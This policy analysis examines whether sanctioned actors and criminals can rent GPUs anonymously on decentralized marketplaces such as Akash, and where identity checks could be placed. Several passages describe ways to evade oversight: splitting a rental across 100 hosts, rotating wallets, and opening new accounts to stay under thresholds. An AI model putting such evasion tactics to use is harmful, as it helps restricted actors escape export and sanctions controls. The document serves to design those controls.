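Sanctioned or export-restricted actors can gain some unmonitored compute, because a customer who pays from a crypto wallet on Akash can rent enough GPUs to run a powerful open model without giving a name. They can't rent enough there to train a leading model from scratch. No well-known public case shows a sanctioned or export-restricted customer using any of these marketplaces, but few people could detect one.

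How much this matters depends on the customer. The three examples in the table use Akash's late-2026 average price of $2.73 an hour for an H100.

| Customer | Example of what it needs | Cost | Could one customer get it on Akash? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese company training a large model | 758 H100s for 90 days | $4.5 million | No, that is three times as many GPUs as the whole network had online in June 2026 |
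| State agency or sanctioned company running an open model | 16 H100s for a year | $383,000 | Probably, if two eight-GPU machines are free |
| Criminal group with a short job | One H100 for three days | $197 | Often |

Unlike a sanctioned company, a Chinese company that isn't on any sanctions or export-control list can usually rent a few H100s legally, so its presence on a marketplace wouldn't show that it was evading restrictions.

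### Training a large model

The November 2026 rule's threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 758 H100s. The amount of computation they can do is

operations = number of GPUs × peak speed × efficiency × time

An H100's peak speed is about 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, which developers often use for training. Efficiency is the share of that speed that a real training run achieves, and 40% is a good result. Ninety days is about 7.78 million seconds, so

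758 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (7.78 × 10^6) ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations

To compare this with actual models, we can use a common rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × text tokens

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion text tokens, and the model uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. That comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 training operations.

| Training run or limit | Operations | Compared with 758 H100s for 90 days |
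|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B, trained over the internet | 4.8 × 10^23 | 0.2 times |
| 758 H100s for 90 days | 2.3 × 10^24 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.4 times |
| Limit in a January 2025 US rule | 10^26 | 43 times |
| xAI's Grok 4 (2025), as estimated by Epoch AI | 5 × 10^26 | About 210 times |

The 10^26 limit comes from the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, that rule would have controlled exports of the parameters of closed models trained with more computation than this. BIS has since rescinded the rule, but the number is still a useful benchmark for a very large model. The 758 H100s would take about ten and a half years to reach it. Developers rarely publish figures for their newest models, but the leading models of late 2026 probably took at least as much computation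 as Grok 4.

A run of 2.3 × 10^24 operations could still produce a useful model. DeepSeek-V3 was competitive with leading American models when it came out, and developers have since learned to get more from the same amount of compute. But a customer would have trouble finding as much hardware on Akash as the threshold allows.

Akash had 249 GPUs online in June 2026, spread across about 61 hosts and including gaming cards. Even if they had all been H100s in one building with fast links, they could have done only about 7.7 × 10^23 operations in 90 days, a third as many as in the example. A more realistic rental is one machine with eight H100s, which could do about 2.5 × 10^22 operations in that time, or 1% of the example, for about $47,000.

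Other networks may have more GPUs. Aethir's *Decentralized GPU Compute* (2026) claims "thousands" of H100s, H200s and B200s across 94 countries. If many of them are in the same data center, one customer could perhaps rent several hundred at once. But Aethir's large customers sign contracts, so that would be more like an ordinary cloud deal than an anonymous rental. No public count shows how many linked H100s a single customer can get on Aethir or io.net.

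Some investors expect better training methods to overcome these limits. Brukhman (2026), in *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race*, argues that decentralized networks are catching up faster than the United States or China. Training Covenant-72B was a real achievement, but it took about a thousandth of the computation that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. *DePIN for AI in 2026*, from the crypto site Coincub, concedes that training a frontier model with all machines working in step still belongs in large centralized data centers.

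### Running an open model

Running a model takes far less hardware. The 16 H100s that can serve DeepSeek-R1 would cost about $32,000 a month on Akash. They would process about 1.4 billion text tokens a day at a fifth of the efficiency DeepSeek reported for its own service. That is enough to give each of 10,000 employees at a ministry or large company more than 100,000 tokens a day.

The H200s that Akash rented in early 2026 would have been enough for this. Sixteen H100s come to about 253,000 TPP, or 2% of the threshold, so the November rule wouldn't normally stop the rental. Sanctions could make the rental illegal, but a host that sees only a wallet address can't tell whether the renter is sanctioned.

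It is less clear whether such a customer would want to rent there. The host could end the lease at any time and, without confidential computing, could read a state agency's documents. An agency that cares about secrecy would probably prefer to run a smaller model on its own computers.

Chinese organizations can also get subsidized computing at home. *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* (Sun, 2026) describes a Beijing development zone that repays firms 40% of their computing costs if they use Chinese chips and 30% if they use others. In March 2025, Shenzhen gave about 40 firms nearly 200 million yuan in training vouchers, which are unlikely to cover anonymous rentals paid for in tokens.

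Some restricted institutions have also obtained their own Nvidia chips despite US restrictions, including the universities covered in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026). These institutions have little reason to rent a few more chips on a decentralized marketplace.

Iranian and Russian organizations probably have fewer good options for getting AI compute than Chinese ones. An Iranian company can't expect a US export license and has no domestic industry making advanced AI chips. If any state or sanctioned customer finds these marketplaces attractive, it is more likely to be an Iranian or Russian organization than a large Chinese AI developer.

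### A few GPUs for a few days

A criminal group might want to run a model for writing scam messages or fine-tune one for its own purposes. Neither takes much computing. By the rule of thumb above, fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes about 4.2 × 10^19 operations. Eight H100s could do that in under four hours, for about $80.

Limits on rental size therefore don't work against this kind of customer. To stop such a customer, a marketplace would have to know who the customer is or what the computing job does, and it often doesn't know either.

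Criminals can also get computing power without paying for it. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, found that attackers increasingly misuse legitimate cloud resources and leave the victims with the bill. Censys' *Hackers Are Attempting to Turn ComfyUI Servers Into a Cryptomining Proxy Botnet* describes attacks on servers that run ComfyUI, an image-generation program, and often have powerful GPUs. The case shows that some criminals already control hardware suitable for AI, but these attackers used it to mine cryptocurrency and relay internet traffic, so it doesn't show that criminals want the hardware for AI.

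Some hosting companies, known as "bulletproof" hosts, specialize in this business. They rent out servers and resist complaints about what their customers do with them. In November 2025, the US and UK sanctioned one of them, Media Land of Russia, according to Scorechain (2025), which sells software for screening crypto payments. An Akash host doesn't promise to resist complaints and may close the lease as soon as it receives one.

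Renting on a marketplace does have one advantage over hijacking a server for a criminal group, because a host is happy to keep a paying customer, while the owner of a hijacked server will want it back. For a job that lasts several days, that may be worth a few hundred dollars.

### Has anyone been caught?

No widely reported indictment, sanctions penalty or threat report appears to describe a sanctioned or export-restricted customer renting GPUs on a decentralized marketplace, though court records or specialist reports may contain a less prominent case.

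The known cases involve related businesses. Sun mentions a $160 million chip-smuggling network that US authorities disrupted in December 2025 and a $2.5 billion smuggling prosecution announced in March 2026. Exodus, a US maker of crypto wallet software, agreed in December 2025 to pay $3.1 million over alleged sanctions violations, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The Treasury also took action against ShapeShift, another crypto business.

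Exodus is the closest comparison because its customers hold their own keys, as wallet customers do on Akash. The settlement suggests that this alone doesn't protect a company from sanctions liability. It doesn't show whether sanctioned people rent GPUs.

Smuggling a GPU is easier to discover than renting one. A smuggled server leaves shipping documents and customs records, and an inspector can visit the building where it is supposed to be. When someone rents a GPU with a crypto wallet, nothing is shipped, and the host has little reason to look at the job as long as the payments arrive.

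The government also does not seem to have looked closely at these marketplaces. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the enforcement branch of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began a review in August 2026 of Chinese companies' access to Nvidia chips abroad. The review was to produce lists of countries with black markets in chips and of countries where Chinese firms use the chips remotely. Lists of countries are a poor way to find a customer whose hosts may be in several of them. When BIS announced the November rule, it gave no estimate of how much computing power restricted users access remotely by any route.

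### What the lack of cases shows

A simple calculation shows how much we can learn from the lack of cases. Suppose there are either 20 restricted customers on the networks or none, and we start out thinking that each is equally likely. If every restricted customer has the same independent chance d of public exposure, then

chance of no public case, if there are 20 = (1 − d)^20

and, having seen no case,

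probability that there are 20 = (1 − d)^20 ÷ [(1 − d)^20 + 1]

| Chance of exposing each customer | Chance of no public case if there are 20 | Probability that there are 20, after seeing no case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 49.5% |
| 1% | 82% | 45% |
| 10% | 12% | 11% |

Nobody knows the real chance that such a customer would be exposed, but 1% seems more plausible than 10%, because wallets are anonymous and no regulator or company is known to be checking them. If the chance is that low, the lack of known cases is very weak evidence that such customers don't exist.

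Spending data is more informative because it puts an upper limit on how much computing restricted customers could have used, without requiring anyone to identify them. Customers rented an average of 84 GPUs on Akash in the first quarter of 2026, so restricted customers can't have averaged more than that. If they all came through the wallet route, the limit is closer to 12 GPUs, the rough estimate for all wallet customers together.

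There is no equally good limit for io.net or Aethir, because outsiders can't check how much of their capacity customers use.

### Large rentals from ordinary data centers

Chinese companies that need thousands of GPUs have mostly sought them in conventional data centers abroad, which was generally legal until November 2026. Stanciuc describes Chinese firms renting compute in countries such as Thailand and Malaysia.

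The BIS review followed a series of strong Chinese models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026. In a post, a senior White House official accused Moonshot of illegally obtaining Nvidia's best chips and using them remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. Bloomberg reported that the White House hadn't coordinated the post with the Commerce Department. Nothing in the post suggests that a decentralized marketplace was involved.

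Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, is the best-documented example of the scale involved. US officials suspect it of helping to move restricted Nvidia chips to China. It is also suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to chips outside China, according to *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026). Selling such access was usually legal at the time.

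The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026) gives the official timeline. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list and federal agents inspected the company in person. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, which the two departments confirmed in November 2026.

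Megaspeed apparently continued to receive chips after the ban. Malaysian trade records show that it imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nvidia says its ban is still in place and that the Commerce Department has since allowed it to send only parts and replacements. The trade records and Nvidia's statement could both be accurate if another seller supplied the chips.

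A GB300 is about two and a half times as fast as an H100 for 16-bit training. At 40% efficiency, 17,544 of them could do about 1.4 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. That is 58 times as many as the 758 H100s could do, and enough to exceed the old 10^26 limit. The records show what Megaspeed imported in one month, but not who used the chips.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and stands by its December 2025 statement that inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of violations, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Nvidia says it investigated and "debunked" the claim that Megaspeed diverted chips to China, but the US criminal investigation remains open.

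The case also shows that a company may be poorly monitored even when its identity and location are known. Nvidia gave US officials a count of the chips that its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed, and Bloomberg found the count was 50,000 too low. That shortfall is about 200 times the number of GPUs on Akash in June 2026. Two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed hardware.

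Estimates for the whole market are larger. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary. If each chip takes about 2 kilowatts, including cooling, that is roughly 750,000 chips. SemiAnalysis also counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers have delayed or canceled since the November rule. Some of that is probably multi-year contracts, but the total is about 2,500 times what customers had ever spent on Akash by early 2026.

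### The case that the networks are a serious gap

The November rule has made conventional rentals harder to get, which could push customers toward less closely watched suppliers. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) cites a CNBC report that companies selling Nvidia chips have told AI cloud providers they won't supply GPUs if any of the capacity will go to Chinese firms. Nvidia's own limit had been half of a provider's GPUs. EconoTimes' *Bitdeer AI Cloud Restricts Access Under U.S. Export Rules* (2026) reports that in early December, the cloud company Bitdeer blocked connections from Country Group D:5 and tightened its KYC reviews for all customers.

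Sun argues that closing one source of AI capability redirects demand to others. If 0.1% of the $12.58 billion moved to decentralized marketplaces, they would gain about $12.6 million, two and a half times Akash's total revenue up to early 2026. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may train their models at home and run them abroad. Scattered GPUs handle inference well, and a customer can spread it over many small rentals for ordinary commercial reasons.

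The supply could grow too. Since the rule took effect, sellers have put thousands of B300 chips on the market, many of them originally meant for data centers serving Chinese firms. Stan reports that B300 rental prices have fallen about 7% in a month. Owners who can't find a large customer might list some of these chips on a marketplace. A single data center with 1,000 B300s would add four times as many GPUs as Akash had online in June.

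A stronger reason for concern is that customers no longer need to train a leading model to use one. Kimi K3, which anyone can download, scored nearly as high on benchmarks at release as the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Stanciuc. It may need more GPUs than DeepSeek-R1, but running a model takes a tiny fraction of the hardware used to train it. The limits on training that make these networks look harmless are much less reassuring when the model is already trained.

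Better models also make each GPU more useful. The best open model that fits on sixteen H100s will probably be more capable in 2028 than today's, so a rental that seems too small to worry about now may become a concern even if the network never adds a GPU.

Aethir has even marketed its network as a hedge against export controls, while also promising to comply with local regulations.

### The case that they are marginal

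Even if demand moved to these marketplaces, Akash couldn't meet much of it. At $2.73 an hour, $12.6 million buys about 4.6 million GPU-hours, or 527 H100s for a year. Akash had fewer than half that many GPUs of any kind online in June. Prices would rise and attract more hosts, but hosts can only list chips they can get, and sellers of those chips face the same license requirements.

A Chinese AI developer would also gain very little from a few dozen scattered H100s. Sun cites researcher Lennart Heim's view that China can still develop competitive individual models, because training one takes only a fraction of the country's total computing capacity. If SemiAnalysis is right about the 1.5 gigawatts, smuggling and other diversion have already brought in thousands of times as many chips as Akash has.

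The companies that would gain most from extra computing are the least suited to renting it on decentralized marketplaces, because they need large clusters with fast links, dependable service and protection for unreleased models. They have also been able to buy some chips openly, since the United States has allowed licensed sales of the H200 to China in 2026.

Akash's permanent public ledger might also deter a careful intelligence agency, although it is less of a worry for a criminal who uses a wallet once.

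The evidence clearly favors the view that these networks matter little for large-scale training. They have too few linked GPUs, a physical limit that applies whether or not anyone checks identities. For criminals, the networks are one convenient source of compute among several, so closing them would probably be an inconvenience but not stop many crimes.

The argument is weaker for a sanctioned organization in Iran or Russia that wants to run an open model. Such an organization needs few enough GPUs for a marketplace to supply, has fewer alternatives than a Chinese company, and may be impossible for the host to recognize. Sixteen H100s would help it significantly, and they would look like any other rental on Akash's dashboard.

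## Where could checks be placed, and at what cost?

Customers could be checked at the front end, the host, the payment, the network's own rules or the chip. The front end is the easiest place because a company runs it and already has an account for each customer. But Akash customers who use a crypto wallet bypass it, and the other places either reveal little about who the customer is or are hard for a government to control.

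### Five places to check

| Where | Who would act | What they could find out | Which rentals it would reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front end | Companies such as Overclock Labs, io.net and RunPod | Name, owners and total use of each account | All on company-run platforms; on Akash, probably most spending but no wallet rentals |
| Host | The owner of each machine | Wallet or IP address; the job, unless the customer encrypts it | All |
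| Payment | Card processors, crypto exchanges, stablecoin issuers | Usually the payer's name, but not the job | Card payments; wallets whose tokens came straight from an exchange |
| Network's rules | Token holders, by vote | Whether an approved company has checked the wallet's owner | All on Akash |
| Chip | Nvidia or the chip's seller | Roughly where the chip is | Only the newest chips |

A front end's operator can ask customers for ownership documents and close an account if the information is false. The main gap is customers who come through resellers. When AkashML sells through OpenRouter, it can check OpenRouter thoroughly without learning anything about the developer who sent the prompt.

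Every rental runs on a host, so checks by hosts would cover every customer, but a refused customer can keep trying other hosts until one accepts. If each suitable host has a 70% chance of recognizing and refusing a particular customer, the chance that all of them refuse is 34% (0.7³) with three hosts and under 3% with ten.

Crypto exchanges know their customers better than hosts do, but they don't see what customers use the tokens for. A withdrawal of AKT to a private wallet looks the same whether the owner plans to rent GPUs or hold the tokens. Stablecoin issuers have little influence on Akash now that its leases are paid for in ACT.

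Akash's wallet customers normally have to turn AKT into ACT before they rent, and the network's rules could require a credential at that step. The credential would be a signed statement that an approved company has checked the wallet's owner. Customers can't send ACT to one another, so a barred customer couldn't buy it from someone else. They could still buy a checked wallet and its key, or wait for AKT's price to fall, because customers can pay in AKT directly when the collateral ratio is too low. A bigger obstacle is that token holders would have to vote for the change, and Akash Network treats access without gatekeepers as a principle. Hosts who lost the vote could copy the open-source software and run a version without the check.

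Checks on the chip itself are the least useful against remote customers. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo from the US think tank IST, describes Nvidia software that can show which country a chip is in. It appears to work only on Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which excludes the H100, H200, A100 and RTX 4090. Early demonstrations of location checks were accurate to a few hundred miles, so a chip in Taiwan could appear to be in mainland China. Even a perfect version would only help find smuggled chips. It would not detect a sanctioned customer renting an H100 in Poland, because the chip is where it should be.

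Conditions on chip sales are more promising. A seller could refuse to supply a data center unless it screens its users and lets auditors check the screening. Members of a working group that Tang and Tran consulted considered this "quite doable" for data centers abroad. Such conditions wouldn't affect second-hand chips or gaming cards bought in a shop.

### Identity checks scaled to compute

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed checking only customers who use a very large amount of computing. Janet Egan was then at the Harvard Kennedy School and Lennart Heim at the Centre for the Governance of AI. They had large cloud companies in mind, and their proposal predates all the rules now in force on remote access. It works as follows:

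1. The cloud company counts each customer's chip-hours, which it already does for billing.
2. It converts them into the number of operations the customer could have performed.
3. It gets a warning when a customer reaches 50% of a threshold, and another at 80%.
4. At the threshold, the customer has to pass a full identity check or lose access.

The full check would cover the customer's company registration, its directors, and anyone who controls the company or owns at least 25% of it. The cloud company would check these details against government registries and ask what the computing is for. It would report high-risk customers to the government, such as those on a sanctions list or with unexplained funding.

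In a comment to BIS that December, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan (2023) supported a starting threshold of 10^26 operations. They calculated that reaching it in 60 days would take about 48,000 H100s and cost at least $350 million.

The scheme has a privacy advantage because the company doesn't need to see the customer's code or data. It would also work with confidential computing, which doesn't hide chip-hours. Egan and Heim point out that a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, while a government can't take back an exported chip.

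But the threshold of 10^26 operations is far too high to matter on a decentralized marketplace. Sixteen H100s, enough to run DeepSeek-R1, would take about 500 years to reach it at 40% efficiency. Egan and Heim designed the scheme for frontier model development and left inference for later work. They also accepted that it would miss smaller models with dangerous uses.

For smaller rentals, Heim and Egan suggested that the Commerce Department collect figures every six months on the total computing each region rents. An increase in rentals by customers in China could mean that developers were splitting up large jobs, or sending small ones abroad to free their own chips for training. Akash's public ledger already shows total rentals, but not which region the customers are in.

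### What the United States has adopted since

The United States hasn't adopted the scheme as a general duty, although parts of it have appeared in other rules. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have covered all foreign customers of US providers, not just the largest, but it never became final. Licenses for selling H200s to China also require KYC, and the government has added identity checks to other chip deals case by case, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026).

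The November 2026 rule has a threshold too, but it works differently:

| | Egan and Heim's scheme | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Operations over time | Computing power available at one time |
| Threshold in H100s | 48,000 for 60 days | About 758 for any length of time |
| Whose access it restricts | Companies on a US restricted list | Companies headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau |
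| Identity check | A detailed list of documents | "Robust due diligence" |

Egan and Heim wanted identity checks first, so that the government could see who was renting and restrict the customers that worried it. They advised against restricting whole countries. The government instead restricted large rentals by country and left data center operators to work out how to identify customers.

Congress could add clearer powers by passing the Remote Access Security Act. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief on the bill, recommends defining cloud infrastructure more broadly than the Senate version does. The definition could determine whether the act covers a marketplace that rents out other people's machines.

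### Renting from 100 hosts at once

Suppose a Chinese AI company wants 800 H100s for 90 days and rents eight from each of 100 hosts. Akash had only about 61 hosts in June 2026, so the company would have to use several networks. The table uses Akash's average price of $2.73 an hour and 40% efficiency.

| | At each host | In total |
|---|---|---|
| H100s | 8 | 800 |
| GPU-hours | 17,280 | 1.73 million |
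| Cost | $47,000 | $4.7 million |
| TPP | 127,000 | 12.7 million |
| Share of the November rule's threshold | 1.1% | 106% |
| Operations | 2.5 × 10^22 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| Share of 10^26 operations | 0.025% | 2.5% |

The total across all 100 hosts is above the November rule's threshold, but each host sees only about 1% of it. The hosts probably aren't "linked data centers", although Morrison Foerster notes that digital links between sites can count. Even if they were, a host that didn't know about the other 99 would have a good defense. The rental is far below the 10^26 threshold, even with all 100 hosts combined.

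One response is to lower the threshold. To catch a job split equally among hosts that don't share information,

threshold at each host = threshold for the whole job ÷ number of hosts

Tang and Tran report that members of their working group reasoned the same way, and thought a job split across ten clusters might require a threshold ten times lower. By that reasoning, the November threshold would fall to 120,000 TPP for 100 hosts. That is less than the TPP of one machine with eight H100s, so the rule would cover every customer who rents a standard H100 server.

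The other response is to add up the customer's rentals. Anyone could do this from Akash's public ledger if the customer used one wallet for all its rentals there. If it used a different wallet for each host, they would also have to trace where the tokens came from.

Egan and Heim suggest that cloud companies compare customer lists using private set intersection, a cryptographic method that reveals only the names two lists have in common. This could ease the antitrust problems that arise when competitors share information about customers. However, the method needs an identifier that is the same on every list, such as a company's tax number. If a customer uses a new wallet for each rental, the lists have no shared identifier to match, so a marketplace would have to identify its customers before it could count their use.

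Splitting a job also has drawbacks for the customer. Heim and Egan argue that developers of frontier models want one large cluster with fast links, which makes evasion easier to spot. They are right about training but not about inference, which a customer can easily spread over many machines.

Banks have faced the same problem. US banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000, and customers split larger transactions into smaller ones to avoid the reports. Congress made this "structuring" a crime. A similar law for computing might deter an established company, but it would be hard to enforce against someone with 100 anonymous wallets.

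### The 2023 argument against controlling cloud access

In May 2023, two US think tanks, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), published a case against restricting China's access to cloud computing. CNAS's *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud* (2023) summarizes the argument that such controls didn't appear feasible and might do harm. CSET published the full argument, which has several steps.

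BIS treated cloud computing as a service outside its regulations, so the only tool left was its power over "US persons", which include American citizens and companies and anyone in the United States. BIS could arguably have banned them from helping to rent advanced chips to customers in China. But a foreign cloud company could then have taken the Americans off its China sales team and kept renting to those customers. No other country had an equivalent power, so American companies would have borne most of the cost.

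CSET pointed out that cloud companies didn't have to record where their customers were. A company would be liable only if BIS later discovered that it had known it was serving China, so controls were likely to be ineffective without know-your-customer (KYC) rules. Even with KYC rules, Chinese companies could perhaps rent enough weaker, uncontrolled chips to get similar performance.

The November 2026 rule addresses the first part of this argument. It applies to American chips instead of American employees, so a foreign data center can't avoid it by changing its sales team. It also depends on where the customer is headquartered, which is harder to disguise than where someone logs in. The United States is still acting largely alone, but Stan reports that it has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and new license requirements.

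The argument about KYC is still strong, particularly for decentralized marketplaces. A large data center serving a Chinese company usually has a contract with a name on it. An Akash host may have only the customer's wallet address, which is close to the situation CSET warned about. The point about weaker chips also still applies, since many gaming cards are outside the rule.

### What would checks cost honest customers and hosts?

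Customers' privacy depends largely on who checks their identities. If 100 hosts each asked a customer for a passport, 100 strangers would have a copy. A single company could instead check the customer once and issue a credential that hosts could verify without learning the customer's name. That company would be a target for thieves, as Coinbase was, but the customer would have to trust only one organization.

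Detecting a large rental split across accounts intrudes more on privacy than checking a single large one. Tang and Tran explain that cloud companies might have to compare payment details, login times and patterns of use across accounts. This would mostly affect researchers, startups and other lawful customers. Some members of their working group replied that a sensible threshold would cover only very large clusters. But a threshold low enough to catch anyone on Akash would also cover a lot of ordinary work.

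A rule that applied to every customer would hurt students and small developers most, especially those without the right documents. Exempting small rentals would solve this, since ten hours on an H100 costs only about $27. But a criminal group can fine-tune a large model for about $80, so an exemption large enough to cover a student project would also cover the criminals.

Home hosts could lose much of their income if they had to pay for the checks themselves. For example, an owner who rents out an RTX 4090 for 25% of the month and keeps $62 after electricity would have about 18 rentals if the average one lasts ten hours. At an invented price of $2 per identity check, checking the customer each time would cost $36, more than half of what the host keeps. Akash is also inviting owners of much older cards, including the GTX 900 series from 2014, to join its waiting list, according to a press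 release that MEXC republished. A card like that might not earn $2 from a whole rental. It would make much more sense for the front end to check each customer once and share the result.

Companies would face costs too. Spheron, which rents out GPUs, calls customer vetting "a structural change" for any GPU cloud with customers abroad. Identity rules can be expensive, as they are for banks. Heim and Egan cite an estimate that financial companies in the United States and Canada spent $56.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. They expect their scheme to cost far less because very few customers would reach the threshold. That reasoning holds for a threshold of 10^26 operations, but not for a rule that covers every customer.

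### Large rentals only, or every customer?

A middle option is to require a full ownership check once a customer has used 10,000 H100-hours in a year, worth $27,300 at Akash's average price. The table compares this with the existing threshold and with checking every customer. The comparison assumes that customers don't change accounts to avoid the check.

| Customer | 12 million TPP | 10,000 H100-hours a year | Every customer |
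|---|---|---|---|
| Student with one H100 for ten hours | No check | No check | Check |
| Criminal group with one H100 for three days | No check | No check | Check |
| Sanctioned organization with 16 H100s for a year | No check | Check after 26 days | Check |
| Company with eight H100s at each of 100 hosts | Probably no check | Check after 52 days if each host counts alone, or 12.5 hours if they count together | Check |

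The existing threshold is cheap for decentralized marketplaces because it hardly affects them. Even Akash as a whole is probably below it.

Checking every customer would cover all four cases, but the cost depends on how thorough the check is. Akash Network counted 126,025 new leases in 2025, and customers spent an average of $25 on each. A hypothetical $2 identity check for every lease would have cost about 8% of spending. The cost would be lower in practice because many customers take out several leases and would need only one check. A full ownership check is much more expensive, and at a hypothetical $500 it would be unreasonable for a $25 lease.

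Few customers would need a full check under the middle option. Customers spent $3.15 million on Akash in 2025, which would buy 2.1 million H100-hours at $1.50 an hour. At most 210 customers could therefore have used at least 10,000 hours each, and checking all of them would have cost up to $105,000, or about 3% of spending.

The assumption about accounts is weak, because a customer with 16 H100s could open a new account every 25 days and never reach the limit. A threshold therefore works only if the marketplace also checks every customer lightly, enough to notice when one comes back. Egan and Heim suggested a similar combination for cloud companies, with light checks for all customers and full ones above the threshold. This looks like the best option for company-run marketplaces. A light check wouldn't reliably catch a criminal with a stolen identity, but it would make repeated anonymous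 rentals harder.

Any such rule also needs enforcement. Egan and Heim describe how US banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, when regulators weren't enforcing them. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty.

### Would customers move to networks without a company?

Stricter checks at front ends would push some customers elsewhere, and those with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to go. Egan and Heim warned that if the United States acted alone, customers who value privacy would move to places with fewer rules. On Akash, customers wouldn't have to change networks, because they could reach the same hosts through the wallet route.

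If wallet customers accounted for 15% of Akash's spending and a new check at Console drove a tenth of the card spending to wallets, the wallet share would rise to 23.5%. Most of the customers who switched would probably be honest people who dislike paperwork, and their presence would make the few dishonest ones harder to pick out.

Front-end checks still have some value even if customers can move. Most spending on Console already comes from customers who prefer the convenience of a card. A sanctioned organization that needs 16 H100s for a year would also have to find hosts that have large machines and are willing to serve it for that long.

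A government can't fine a network that has no company behind it, but the network's hosts still need chips. Chip sellers could refuse to supply data centers that accept payment from unchecked crypto wallets, much as some now refuse to supply those that rent to Chinese firms. That could keep new H200s and B300s from being rented out this way, but not the RTX 4090s that people already have at home.
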